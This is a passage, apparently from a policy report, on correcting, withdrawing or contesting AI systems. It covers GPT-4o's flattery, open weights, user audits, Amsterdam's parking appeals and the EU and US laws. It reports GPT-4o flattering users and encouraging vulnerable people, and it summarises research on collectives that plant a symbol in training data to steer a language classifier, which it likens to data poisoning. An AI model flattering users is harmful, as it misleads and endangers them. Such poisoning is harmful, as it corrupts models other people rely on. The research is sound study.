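This is real progress for hazards that come from particular knowledge, because developers can find and remove the relevant documents. It probably wouldn't do much about sycophancy, because flattery is a way of answering that can appear in a conversation about anything, with no separate body of text to leave out. Even a very robust safeguard only reduces the need for a recall, without making one possible.

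### The case for openness

Open weights also let users reverse a different kind of mistake, a maker's decision to drop a useful model. With the weights, users could have kept running GPT-4o themselves or paid another company to run it, without having to persuade OpenAI to keep it available. Outside researchers could have compared the April update with the previous version and measured the flattery directly. They could also have tried to repair the model instead of waiting for OpenAI.

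In late July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. According to 量子位, the coalition argued that this would be safe because OpenAI's assessment from August 2024 had rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action.

That argument has two weaknesses. The assessment is older than the version the coalition wants, and those ratings don't cover the harm alleged in the lawsuits. A model can be useless to someone planning a biological attack and still encourage a suicidal person. If OpenAI published the weights, anyone could offer the model to vulnerable people without OpenAI's protections, and a court that later ruled for the families could not recover every copy.

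Publishing the weights is therefore irreversible, whereas keeping them private leaves OpenAI free to publish later. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's reasoning gives the company some reason to wait, at least until the courts have established more about what the model did. But waiting preserves the option to publish only if OpenAI keeps the weights, so the coalition's more modest request matters. It asked OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete GPT-4o, even if the company had not decided whether to release the model. By October 2026, OpenAI had not responded.

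In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of those it used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it continued to offer the model to paying users.

Storing a model's weights costs little compared with running the model for the public, and it keeps open the option of reversing a withdrawal later. Researchers or a court might need the exact version that gave someone harmful advice years earlier. Anthropic's promise to store weights has limits, because the company still decides who can use a stored model, and the promise need not outlast the company. To reproduce a user's conversation from 2025, someone would need the system prompt in use at the time, software that can still run the model, and a record of any switch to a different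 model during the conversation, as well as the weights.

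## Experiments and interviews on user participation and fallback skills

ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery during ordinary use. Researchers have also studied what faults users can find when asked to look for them, and what users can change by acting together. Other researchers have interviewed the officials who would have to respond. These studies are better controlled than case reports, but most end before anyone has to decide whether to repair or withdraw a system.

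### Ordinary users as auditors

In an algorithm audit, an auditor feeds a system many inputs and studies its outputs, usually because they can't see inside it. Experts carry out most audits and test for the problems they think of, so they can miss problems that users notice quickly. For example, Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic image cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. They tested different pictures, posted the results, and argued over what they meant.

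DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how users look for harmful behavior in algorithms. They chose 23 of 65 volunteers, aiming for a varied group. Each participant spent about an hour searching Google Images for harmful results and talking through the search. They then kept a diary for 14 days, reporting possible harm in any system they used, and later met in groups to discuss some of the examples.

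The diaries produced 160 reports of possible bias or other harm. The 23 participants each earned $5 a report for up to six reports ($30), so they were paid for at most 138. They submitted at least 22 without pay, which suggests that some of them cared about the task.

Participants mostly relied on their own experience to decide where to look, and discussing examples with others helped them understand what they had found. A group's findings will therefore depend on who is in it. No volunteer described themselves as very conservative, and the final group had twice as many women as men.

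DeVos and colleagues counted reports of potential harm, not confirmed faults. Their total shows that users can produce plenty of evidence, but not how often their reports are false alarms. The invented city would need that rate before deciding how to respond to complaints. If 40 of the 160 reports were mistaken, someone would have to check all 160 to identify them.

One person also sees very little of a large system. To help with this, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel and tried it on Perspective API, widely used software that scores how toxic a comment is. The user rates a small number of comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate thousands more, using the individual ratings in the software's training data. The user can then see which topics they and the software disagree on most, look at examples, and write a report.

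Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel and found problems that formal audits had already identified, along with some that had received less attention. The software they examined missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed.

This is a good result for 17 people, but the method needs training data that a company may refuse to share. Disagreement with the software also does not necessarily mean the software is wrong, since people disagree about what is toxic. The method suits questions of judgement better than benefit payments, where the law sets the right amount and the difficulty is finding the software's errors.

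Lam told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the aim was to help non-technical people convince developers that a problem deserves attention. *WeAudit* (2025) included industry practitioners for this reason. Its 45 users spent three weeks auditing the image generator Stable Diffusion, and ten practitioners then assessed the tool while looking at the users' reports. This design is better for studying correction, because a report is useful only if someone who can change the system understands it.

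Chatbots are harder to audit than a toxicity score because the quality of an answer depends on what the user wanted. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that communities can run themselves to collect ordinary conversations, along with what each user was trying to do and whether they thought it worked. This could reveal that a chatbot gives tenants fluent but useless advice. The system might not have detected the problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o, since many users seemed pleased with its answers.

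Practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) also described trouble recruiting users, acting on their reports, and overcoming obstacles inside their own organisations. Many companies recruit through crowdworking sites, where people do small online tasks for pay. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project that designed auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, warns that this may not give the most productive results. This fits what DeVos and colleagues found, because a random crowdworker may never have experienced the harm in question.

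According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), some user audits have led major technology companies to change an algorithm or stop using it. These examples have the same selection problem as the collections of withdrawn systems.

### Changing a model through its data

Users who audit a system still need the company to agree with them. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a way to change a model without the company's agreement. Many platforms train their models on users' data, so a group that coordinates changes to its own data can change what the model learns. The paper calls such a group a collective.

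Suppose a site for freelancers uses software to classify people's skills from their CVs. The members of a collective put an unusual symbol in their CVs and label themselves as web developers. The software learns to associate the symbol with web development, and then tends to classify anyone who uses it as a web developer.

Hardt and colleagues worked out how large the collective has to be. If the software makes the best possible predictions from its data, the method works for at least this share of people:

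1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α

Here α is the collective's share of the population, and ξ is the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the symbol. Δ measures how strongly those ordinary CVs point to some other skill, and is at most 1.

In the worst case, where Δ is 1, the method works for at least 98 per cent of people if one ordinary CV in 10,000 contains the symbol and 0.5 per cent of people join the collective. If one ordinary CV in 100 contains it instead, the collective needs about 9 per cent of the population to guarantee 90 per cent success. A rare symbol works better because members only have to outnumber the few other people who use it.

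The researchers then tested the idea on 29,783 real CVs from a freelancing platform. They inserted a small dash-like symbol after every 20 words in some of the 25,000 CVs used for training, and trained a language model to recognise up to ten computing skills. They repeated this in more than 2,000 training runs with collectives of different sizes.

| What the collective could change | What it wanted | Share it needed |
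|---|---|---|
| Text and skill labels | Control of the model's predictions | Under 0.5% of all CVs, or fewer than 125 |
| Text only | The chosen skill among those predicted | About 10% of CVs with that skill |
| Text only | The chosen skill as the top prediction | No consistent success |

Freelancers may have no way to change the labels a platform uses, so the results for text alone are probably more realistic. For the three skills tested, 10 per cent of the CVs with that skill was about 275, 575 and 1,250 people. More thorough training also made the model easier to steer, because it learned the association with the symbol more reliably.

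Hardt and colleagues edited the CVs themselves, on a copy of the data, and no platform tried to stop them. A real company could delete an odd symbol as soon as it noticed one. The experiment is strong evidence that very little data can change a model, but it did not test how hard it would be to recruit 125 freelancers who all follow the same instructions. Hardt and colleagues also revised the paper in 2024 to correct how their formulas treat software with less than ideal predictions, a case the version above leaves out.

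### Why removing a bias takes more people

Planting a symbol doesn't correct anything by itself, because it could help an unqualified person just as much as a qualified one whom the software had overlooked. Security researchers study nearly the same technique as an attack called data poisoning.

Hardt and colleagues also analysed a goal much closer to correction, which is to make a model ignore information such as a sensitive personal characteristic. Each member of the group changes the label on their own data to the one that would be most likely if the characteristic were unknown. Once enough people do this, the characteristic does little to improve the model's predictions.

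The number of people this takes depends on how much the characteristic matters in the original data. If knowing it changes the probability of some label by 5 percentage points on average, the paper's formula guarantees a collective 90 per cent success only if half the population joins. If the average change is 1 point, a sixth is enough. Smaller groups might also succeed, since the formula gives only the size that guarantees success. The CV experiments did not test this, because they covered only the planting of symbols. It makes sense that removing a bias would take more people than planting a rare symbol, because they have to outweigh all the data that produced the bias, while almost nothing in the data competes with a rare symbol.

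It is probably harder to recruit people for this too. Hardt and colleagues adapt Mancur Olson's argument about free riders: joining costs a person c, success is worth S to members, and outsiders get a share γ of that benefit without joining. It is worth joining only if

S > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose success, S, can be at most 1 and joining subtracts 0.2 from a member's benefit. If outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once success reaches 0.4. If outsiders get 90 per cent of it, success would have to reach 2, which is impossible, so nobody joins. Members who plant a symbol can keep it secret and get most of the benefit themselves. When a model stops using a sensitive characteristic, its treatment of everyone changes, whether they joined or not, so this more public-spirited campaign needs more people and gives each of them less reason to join.

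A collective also needs to know what the rest of the data looks like, which is hard for one person to find out. Members can pool their data to estimate it, and *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) develops ways for them to calculate, before they act, how much influence they will have.

### Several groups on one platform

Real campaigns usually involve more than one organisation. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) extended the CV experiment to two groups, each with its own symbol and chosen label. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) provided guarantees for any number of groups.

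One campaign can accidentally defeat another with similar aims if the two don't communicate. For example, a group with 0.6 per cent of the population might attach a symbol that nobody else uses to the label "qualified", while another group, with 0.8 per cent, happens to attach the same symbol to "experienced". The model can give only one label, so the larger group succeeds and the smaller one fails. Both could have succeeded if they had chosen different symbols. If they had agreed on the symbol and the label, they would have had a combined strength of 1.4 per cent.

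Battiloro and colleagues also show how a group can calculate a guarantee while knowing little about the other groups, though the less it knows, the weaker the guarantee. They checked their results on simulated data and US Census data, not on a working platform.

A platform can also weaken a collective without meaning to. Differential privacy is a way of training a model that limits how much any one person's data can affect it, usually by adding random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies its effect on collectives and, according to Battiloro and colleagues, found that it can stop them from succeeding. The same measure that protects each user's data therefore also makes it harder for users to influence the model together.

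Collective action of this kind works only on systems that learn from the data of the people who object. Robodebt applied a fixed formula, so its victims could not have changed it by coordinating what they reported. Most people who claim benefits also can't safely alter their data, since an office could treat a false entry as fraud. Freelancers, musicians and drivers can alter theirs more freely. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes research on how collectives could get more exposure for underrepresented artists on streaming services or raise prices on ride-hailing platforms.

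### What an appeal corrects

Appealing requires much less of people than a data campaign does. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes Amsterdam's parking enforcement, which has both automated checks and a way to object to them. Cars with cameras read number plates as they drive through the city, and software compares the plates with a national parking register. If a driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector looks at four photos to see whether the software misread the plate or the driver was, for example, unloading. If the inspector is unsure, a colleague rides over on a scooter to look. Fined drivers have six weeks to object on a website that shows them the photos.

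Alfrink (2024) explains in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* that it became clear only after the city had started using the cars that some circumstances justified an exemption. The city then added the human review and the website. It could fix the procedure without replacing the cars or the software that reads the plates.

Many errors can remain even when most appeals succeed. Suppose a system like this produces 1,000 wrong fines in a year, 200 drivers object and 180 of them win. The city could truthfully report that 90 per cent of appeals succeeded, but 820 people would still have paid a fine they didn't owe. The share of wrong fines that appeals corrected, 18 per cent in this example, is a more useful figure. To estimate it, the city would have to check a random sample of uncontested fines.

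Amsterdam's legal department phones people who have started an appeal so that they feel heard, looks for another solution, and gives them the chance to withdraw. This may spare them a stressful procedure. But a withdrawn appeal could mean that the city solved the problem or that the person gave up. Asking people whether they feel the city listened to them would not show which, so a record of the final decision is also needed.

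People also differ in how readily they object. Civil servants told Alfrink and colleagues about "reporting inequality": richer neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and get better service as a result. Appeals could favour richer neighbourhoods in the same way. Suppose the 1,000 wrong fines fall equally on a rich and a poor district, and that 30 per cent of drivers in the rich one object, but only 10 per cent in the poor one. If 90 per cent of the objections succeed, the city will cancel 135 fines in the rich district and 45 in the poor one. The appeals reduce errors in both districts but create an inequality between them, leaving 365 wrong fines in the rich district and 455 in the poor one.

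The city could avoid much of this by treating appeals as evidence about the system. If 100 of the 180 successful objections concerned delivery vans on the same few streets, staff could find and cancel every similar fine, including those of drivers who never complained.

### Five ways for a dispute to change a system

Whether a city does this depends on where its staff send the information. Between May and September 2022, Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI. They first showed each one a two-minute video about an imaginary camera car that looks for rubbish. In the video, residents object to the car, discuss their concerns with a city representative and get the system changed. The interviews then covered what would prevent this in real life.

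From the answers, the researchers drew up a model with five routes, which they call loops:

1. **Individual decisions.** A resident contests a decision, such as a fine.
2. **Development.** Residents influence the software while the city is building or changing it.
3. **Policy.** Residents influence the policy that the software carries out.
4. **From appeals to software.** Staff look for patterns across many appeals and change the software.
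5. **From appeals to policy.** Staff use those patterns to get the policy itself reconsidered.

Elections connect all of this because residents choose the council that sets the policy. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that a fully contestable system needs all five loops. They found that Amsterdam focused on individual decisions and participation in development.

The lack of a connection between appeals and the software shows how differently a city can treat the software's users and the people subject to it. Staff who reviewed the software's results could report flaws through a management system linked to the developers' own tools, and others could trace what happened to each report. Residents couldn't report flaws there directly, but they could phone a central number and the city would pass the message on. The city also had no arrangement for using residents' corrections to retrain a machine-learning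 model.

Several civil servants thought the city usually received complaints but often failed to act on them, because responsibility was split between departments. A question about parking might go to a district office, then to parking enforcement, and then to an officer on the street. One civil servant said staff tended to dismiss people who complained as difficult, and that after ten complaints staff should think, "There might be something wrong so let us look at that."

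Developers turn a council's policy into rules and then into code. A newly elected council may change the policy, but the civil servants said that the city had no routine for updating the code to match, so residents could still receive decisions based on a policy they had voted out.

Contracts caused further delay. Amsterdam's service contracts with companies typically lasted three years. If the city decided during that time that a supplier should be more open about its software, it sometimes had to wait for the next contract. Systems the city built itself were easier to change, and some outside developers accepted contracts that allowed changes partway through.

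The study interviewed only seventeen people in one city, a small sample, and ten of them worked in innovation and research. The researchers found most of them through earlier interviewees' recommendations and did not interview residents. The study is therefore much better evidence about obstacles inside the city government than about what it is like to object to a decision. Officials can also be wrong about their critics. One thought that an advisory council had not fully understood a proposed system for assessing benefit applications, apparently Smart Check, which the city later dropped because it performed poorly.

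### How much power participants get

The Amsterdam civil servants liked the idea of hearing from residents during development, and the city often tested early versions of software with them. But these residents could usually influence only the individual project, not the decision to use software for that purpose. They also spoke only for themselves, and the city had no arrangement for someone to represent a group, such as tenants or disabled people, and be accountable to it.

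Other accounts describe the same pattern in companies. *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023), an essay from the American research institute Data & Society, says that companies mostly ask people whether a product is easy to use, not whether it fits their values. It adds that AI developers seldom seek users' views until it is too late to make major changes to the model or its data. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) says that most participation in AI projects is brief or limited to one phase, while experts still decide which problem to solve and what happens after launch.

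Mushkani and colleagues base that statement on earlier publications, not their own count, so it is better evidence of what researchers in the field think than of an exact proportion. But it is consistent with the review of 80 participatory projects cited on the OECD's site.

Their own study consisted of four three-hour workshops in Montréal with 20 people: nine researchers, six industry workers and five civil society advocates. Participants wanted communities to have more authority, and the researchers proposed that communities should be able to veto a system and take part in every phase, including maintenance. These proposals seem sensible, but they came from specialists in a single round of workshops, and the study did not test whether a community with a veto corrects more faults.

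Because of Collingridge's dilemma, a single consultation will often come either before the faults are visible or after they have become hard to correct. Longer involvement takes money. One workshop participant said community members could keep up monthly meetings only if the budget covered childcare and travel. For 15 people at an assumed 60 euros each per meeting, that would be 10,800 euros a year, much less than the claimants in the invented city lost in a single month. A consultation that ends before anyone uses the system costs less, but it may do little more than give the system legitimacy.

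### Whether staff could take over again

Even if residents persuade a city to switch off an automated system, someone still has to do the work. In Amsterdam's parking system, the inspectors who look at photos and their colleagues who ride out on scooters might seem to be a ready fallback, because they know the rules and already decide the doubtful cases.

Parking inspectors would still have the skill to work without camera cars, but there may be too few of them. Alfrink and colleagues cite research which found that, outside the densest parts of a city, traditional patrols soon cost more than the fees bring in. A city that gave up its camera cars might have to hire many more inspectors or stop checking some districts.

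Human review of the results also doesn't guarantee that anyone practises the underlying skill. Alfrink and colleagues concluded that Amsterdam used human review more to comply with the law than to control quality. An inspector who confirms almost every result may satisfy a legal requirement for years without anyone finding out whether the inspector would catch a serious error.

The staff responsible for a system may not understand it well enough to replace it either. One civil servant recalled colleagues describing a model as 80 per cent accurate because it scored 0.8 on a measure called intersection over union. This measure takes two outlines, such as the one the software draws around a rubbish bag and the correct one, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. A score of 0.8 means that the outlines match well, not that the software finds 80 per cent of the bags. A manager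 who confuses the two measures could badly misjudge how much work people would have to take over.

Amsterdam examined its pilots more closely than the systems in daily use, although moving a successful pilot into daily use could take three to five years. The civil servants said that monitoring and maintenance got too little attention once a system was running, and that the city needed the original developers to stay involved for some time. An office that loses those developers may be unable to repair the system or to work without it.

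It is difficult to measure whether people lose a skill because of AI. The students who did worse in an exam after practising with GPT-4 had used it for a short time, whereas an office may use a system for ten years. Testing an office's staff before it adopts a system and again some years later can easily give the wrong answer.

Suppose the invented city's caseworkers calculate 94 out of 100 payments correctly by hand before the city adopts the calculator, and 86 two years later. Lack of practice may explain the fall, but so may the retirement of experienced caseworkers or a government change that made the rules more complicated. If the office now calculates by hand only the cases that the software can't handle, the later cases are also harder, and the staff would appear to have got worse even if they had lost no skill.

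The city could rule out that last possibility by giving staff the same kind of test cases both times. To account for the others, it would need to compare its staff with caseworkers who had no calculator. If caseworkers in a neighbouring city without one went from 94 to 90 over the same two years, about half of the eight-point fall probably had nothing to do with the software. The two cities might still differ in other ways, so it would be better to choose at random which offices get the calculator.

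An office can also lose its fallback through staff turnover, even if no caseworker forgets how to work by hand. If 15 per cent of the staff leave each year and their replacements learn only the software, then after five years 44 per cent of the staff will have worked by hand, and after ten years 20 per cent. The office could prevent this by teaching every new caseworker to calculate a payment without the software and having them do it often enough to stay good at it.

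## Laws that require reversibility and the record of their use

Teaching every new caseworker to calculate payments by hand costs money each year, and a manager with a tight budget will be tempted to stop. A law could require managers to keep the training. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed several rules that help people stop automated systems or undo the harm they cause, though they wrote most of these rules for other purposes, such as product safety or data protection.

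The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to treating reversibility as a standard in its own right. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those that judge benefit claims or rank job applicants. Before the European Commission adds another use to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to consider how easily people could correct or reverse the system's results. *Avoiding the iron cage of AI technocracy* (2025), a conference paper, proposes a similar test, not yet adopted, for all AI in public systems for digital identity, payments and data exchange. The test, called the "forgiveness factor", weighs the harm a use might cause and whether anyone could reverse it.

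### Registers and impact assessments

People need to know that a system exists before they can object to it. New York City's Local Law 35 requires the city to publish a yearly report on the algorithmic tools its agencies use. The March 2026 report documented a record number of tools, according to a city spokesman quoted by City & State (2026). But a state audit published that August found that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, so the increase may mean that agencies bought more software, or only that more agencies reported what they use.

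The AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems, where suppliers register their products and public bodies register their use of them. If a supplier decides that a product with a listed high-risk purpose is harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules, it must register that decision too. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, shortened the form for these exempted products but kept the duty to register them. If a supplier fails to register a high-risk system, a national authority can order the supplier to do so and eventually take the product off the market, as the European Commission's *Article 83* page explains.

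Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system might affect people's rights before they first use it. Under the Omnibus, they can reuse parts of the assessments they already make under data protection law, and the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire. This saves work, but it could encourage the kind of consultation that Pandey and Saxena criticise, in which an agency completes the paperwork but changes nothing.

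### New York City's hiring law

There is more evidence on compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 than with most rules of this kind. The law took effect in 2023 and covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotion. According to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use such a tool in the city without a bias audit and the required notices.

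For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use what employers disclose.

The 373 employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it, so a missing audit may mean that an employer ignored the law, doesn't use such a tool, or decided that its tool doesn't count. The 18 published audits would amount to 90 per cent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but only 9 per cent if 200 did. A regulator therefore can't tell compliance from evasion, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

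Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit and found 116 published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They had great difficulty finding the audits and extracting the figures.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found 17 potential breaches among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints. The Comptroller also said, in an announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had trouble spotting breaches when employers disclosed nothing, and that applicants often don't know a tool has screened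 them.

The 17 breaches were only potential, but the state audit still fills a gap in the student study by showing that the regulator missed problems other officials could find. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the published ones, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

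Even full compliance might correct very little, because the city does not require employers to act on bad audit results. The audits can also hide bad results. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 counts as a warning. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs, and a tool selects 60 men and 40 women for the first job and 40 men and 60 women for the second. The ratio for each job is 0.67, but combining the jobs gives 100 men and 100 women selected, a ratio of 1.0. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance appears to combine data this way across jobs and even employers.

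### Stopping a system under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the duty to stop a high-risk system falls first on its suppliers and the organizations that use it. Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that the person overseeing it can reverse individual results and stop the whole system safely. Article 26 requires an organization using the system to suspend it if there is reason to believe that normal use presents a risk, and to tell the supplier and the authorities. Under Article 20, a supplier that believes its system breaks the Act must immediately repair it, disable it or take it off the market.

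These duties start only when a supplier or office concludes that something is wrong. The British Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was sound, so a rule like Article 26 might have made no difference there.

Under Article 79, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices unsafe products, must evaluate any system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the supplier or user to repair, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If they don't, the authority can ban or recall the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, the authority can also act against a high-risk system that follows every rule but is still dangerous.

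In the Act, "withdrawal" only stops further supply of a product, while "recall" takes the product out of use where customers already have it. If an authority had ordered only the withdrawal of PredPol, no new city could have bought it, but the police forces that already had it could have kept using it.

The Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 93 allows it to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall could not remove copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

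The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect a company's premises, order it to keep its records and make its promises legally binding. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a continuing breach at 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company with yearly revenue of 20 billion euros, that would be about 2.7 million euros a day.

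These powers have almost no record of use. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) found no formal action over a prohibited AI practice by April 2026, more than a year after the prohibitions took effect. National authorities could not impose fines for violations until August 2025.

### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties just before they were due to begin.

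| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before then |
| Complaints to market surveillance authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
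| Human oversight, corrective action and impact assessment for high-risk uses such as benefits and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same design and correction duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 a claimant can therefore complain about a system that judges benefit claims, but the rules it would most likely break do not apply yet. An authority could still act if the system used a prohibited practice or hid from people that they were dealing with AI.

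Older systems have even longer to comply. Under Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as amended, a high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030. An office that launches a system on 1 December 2027 therefore has two years and eight months to comply, while an office that launches one the next day must comply immediately.

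The exemption also covers later copies, because European Union lawmakers tied it to the date the first unit of a product went on sale or into use. A private employer could buy an unchanged hiring program in 2029 and stay outside the rules if someone in the EU lawfully bought or used the same program before December 2027.

This gives suppliers a reason to avoid thorough repairs, especially to the systems that most need redesigning. Correcting one wrong rule would probably not count as a significant change to the design, but rebuilding a biased model might, and all the duties would then apply at once.

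Some systems will never fall under the Act, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. The invented city's calculator probably falls outside that definition, and so would Robodebt's averaging formula.

### Federal agencies in the United States

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets out when US federal agencies must stop using AI. For "high-impact" uses, which include decisions about access to government benefits, an agency must test the system before launch, monitor it, train its operators and offer people a human review or an appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet these requirements until it does.

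This reverses the usual burden, because an office has to act to keep a system rather than to end it. But the agency itself judges whether a use is high-impact and whether it complies. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or obstruct critical work. A claimant normally can't sue to enforce an instruction from one part of the government to another.

It is also hard to tell how often the memorandum has led an agency to retire a system. Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, including some they have retired, but managers may have dropped those tools because they were expensive or didn't work, not because of the memorandum.

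### Undoing the harm

An order to stop a system rarely deals with the decisions the system has already made. People in Europe can often challenge those decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and covers simple calculators as well as AI. It restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, and in many cases lets the person affected demand a human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

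The GDPR also covers the false income figures that the invented city passed to its housing department. A household can have its figure corrected, and under Article 19 the city must then tell everyone it sent the figure to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An office that never kept a list of recipients might use that exception to avoid notifying them.

The AI Act requires offices to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short if a fault goes unnoticed for longer. In the invented city, nobody found the fault for a year, so an office that kept logs only for the minimum period would have lost those for half of the wrong payments.

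The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, has made companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that held them to delete them too.

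FTC orders to delete a model stop a company from profiting from something it should never have built. But they depend on the FTC choosing to bring a case, and they don't remedy the harm to a shopper whom staff followed or threw out because the model wrongly flagged them. Deletion can make that harm harder to remedy, because nobody can run the deleted model to find out whom it wrongly flagged. A regulator that wants both deletion and a remedy could have an independent body keep a sealed copy of the model until every claim is settled.

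People can also seek compensation. An EU directive on defective products covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. It allows claims for injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damaged property, but not for underpaid benefits or a lost job. Discrimination law may help someone who has lost a job. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists an American case in which iTutorGroup, a tutoring company accused of age discrimination in hiring, paid $365,000.

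### What groups can do for affected people

Each of these remedies works better if a standing organisation can use it for many people at once. The AI Act offers the easiest route. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority under *Article 85* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A tenants' group, for example, can do this without finding a victim or paying a lawyer. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page describes individuals' complaints as "an essential contribution" to enforcement, but the authority only has to take a complaint into account, and Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

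Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person ask a non-profit organisation that works in data protection to complain or go to court for them. Member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's request. In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that national law could allow this, in a case that a German consumer federation had brought against Meta. In countries that allow it, a group can challenge a system even if the people affected don't know that it was used to make decisions about them. In other countries, the group must first find an affected person willing to authorise the complaint.

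A third law, the Representative Actions Directive, lets approved organisations ask a court to stop a company's conduct and to order compensation for a group of consumers. Since 27 July 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. For people who bought a faulty chatbot subscription, this could solve the collective action problem Mancur Olson described, in which no one person has enough at stake to pay a lawyer. It will probably not help benefit claimants, because they are not customers of the benefits office.

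### Leaving a supplier and ending by default

The EU's Data Act helps customers switch cloud computing providers. Since September 2025, a provider may require no more than two months' notice, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, it may no longer charge for switching.

If the invented city's calculator ran in the cloud, the Data Act would remove a less important obstacle but might not reduce the 220,000 euros that leaving would cost after ten years. Most of that sum is for new software and retraining, and the rest is a fee for ending the contract early, which the Act still allows for fixed-term contracts. The city would do better to negotiate that fee before signing, along with a right to its data in a usable form and the supplier's help during the move. M-25-22, a US federal memorandum on buying AI, tells agencies to put terms against lock-in into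 new contracts.

A sunset clause goes further and ends a law, contract or permission on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so an office has to reconsider the system even if nobody complains. In the two-year example, suppose the city pays €5,000 for a reliable review of each system after the first year and stops all the bad ones. In thousands of euros, the review would be worth 0.3 × 90 − 5 = 22, compared with about 11.5 for investigating only the systems that outsiders objected to when those outsiders were fairly unreliable.

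That advantage disappears if the review is a formality. If reviewers properly examine only one system in ten and approve the rest automatically, but charge the same fee every time, the review is worth 2.7 − 5 = −2.3. Legislators often renew expiring laws. The US Congress extended the surveillance power known as Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, though it added some restrictions. A sunset clause therefore works best if it also specifies what evidence the office must produce to renew the system, and who will check that evidence.

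### From a complaint to a withdrawn system

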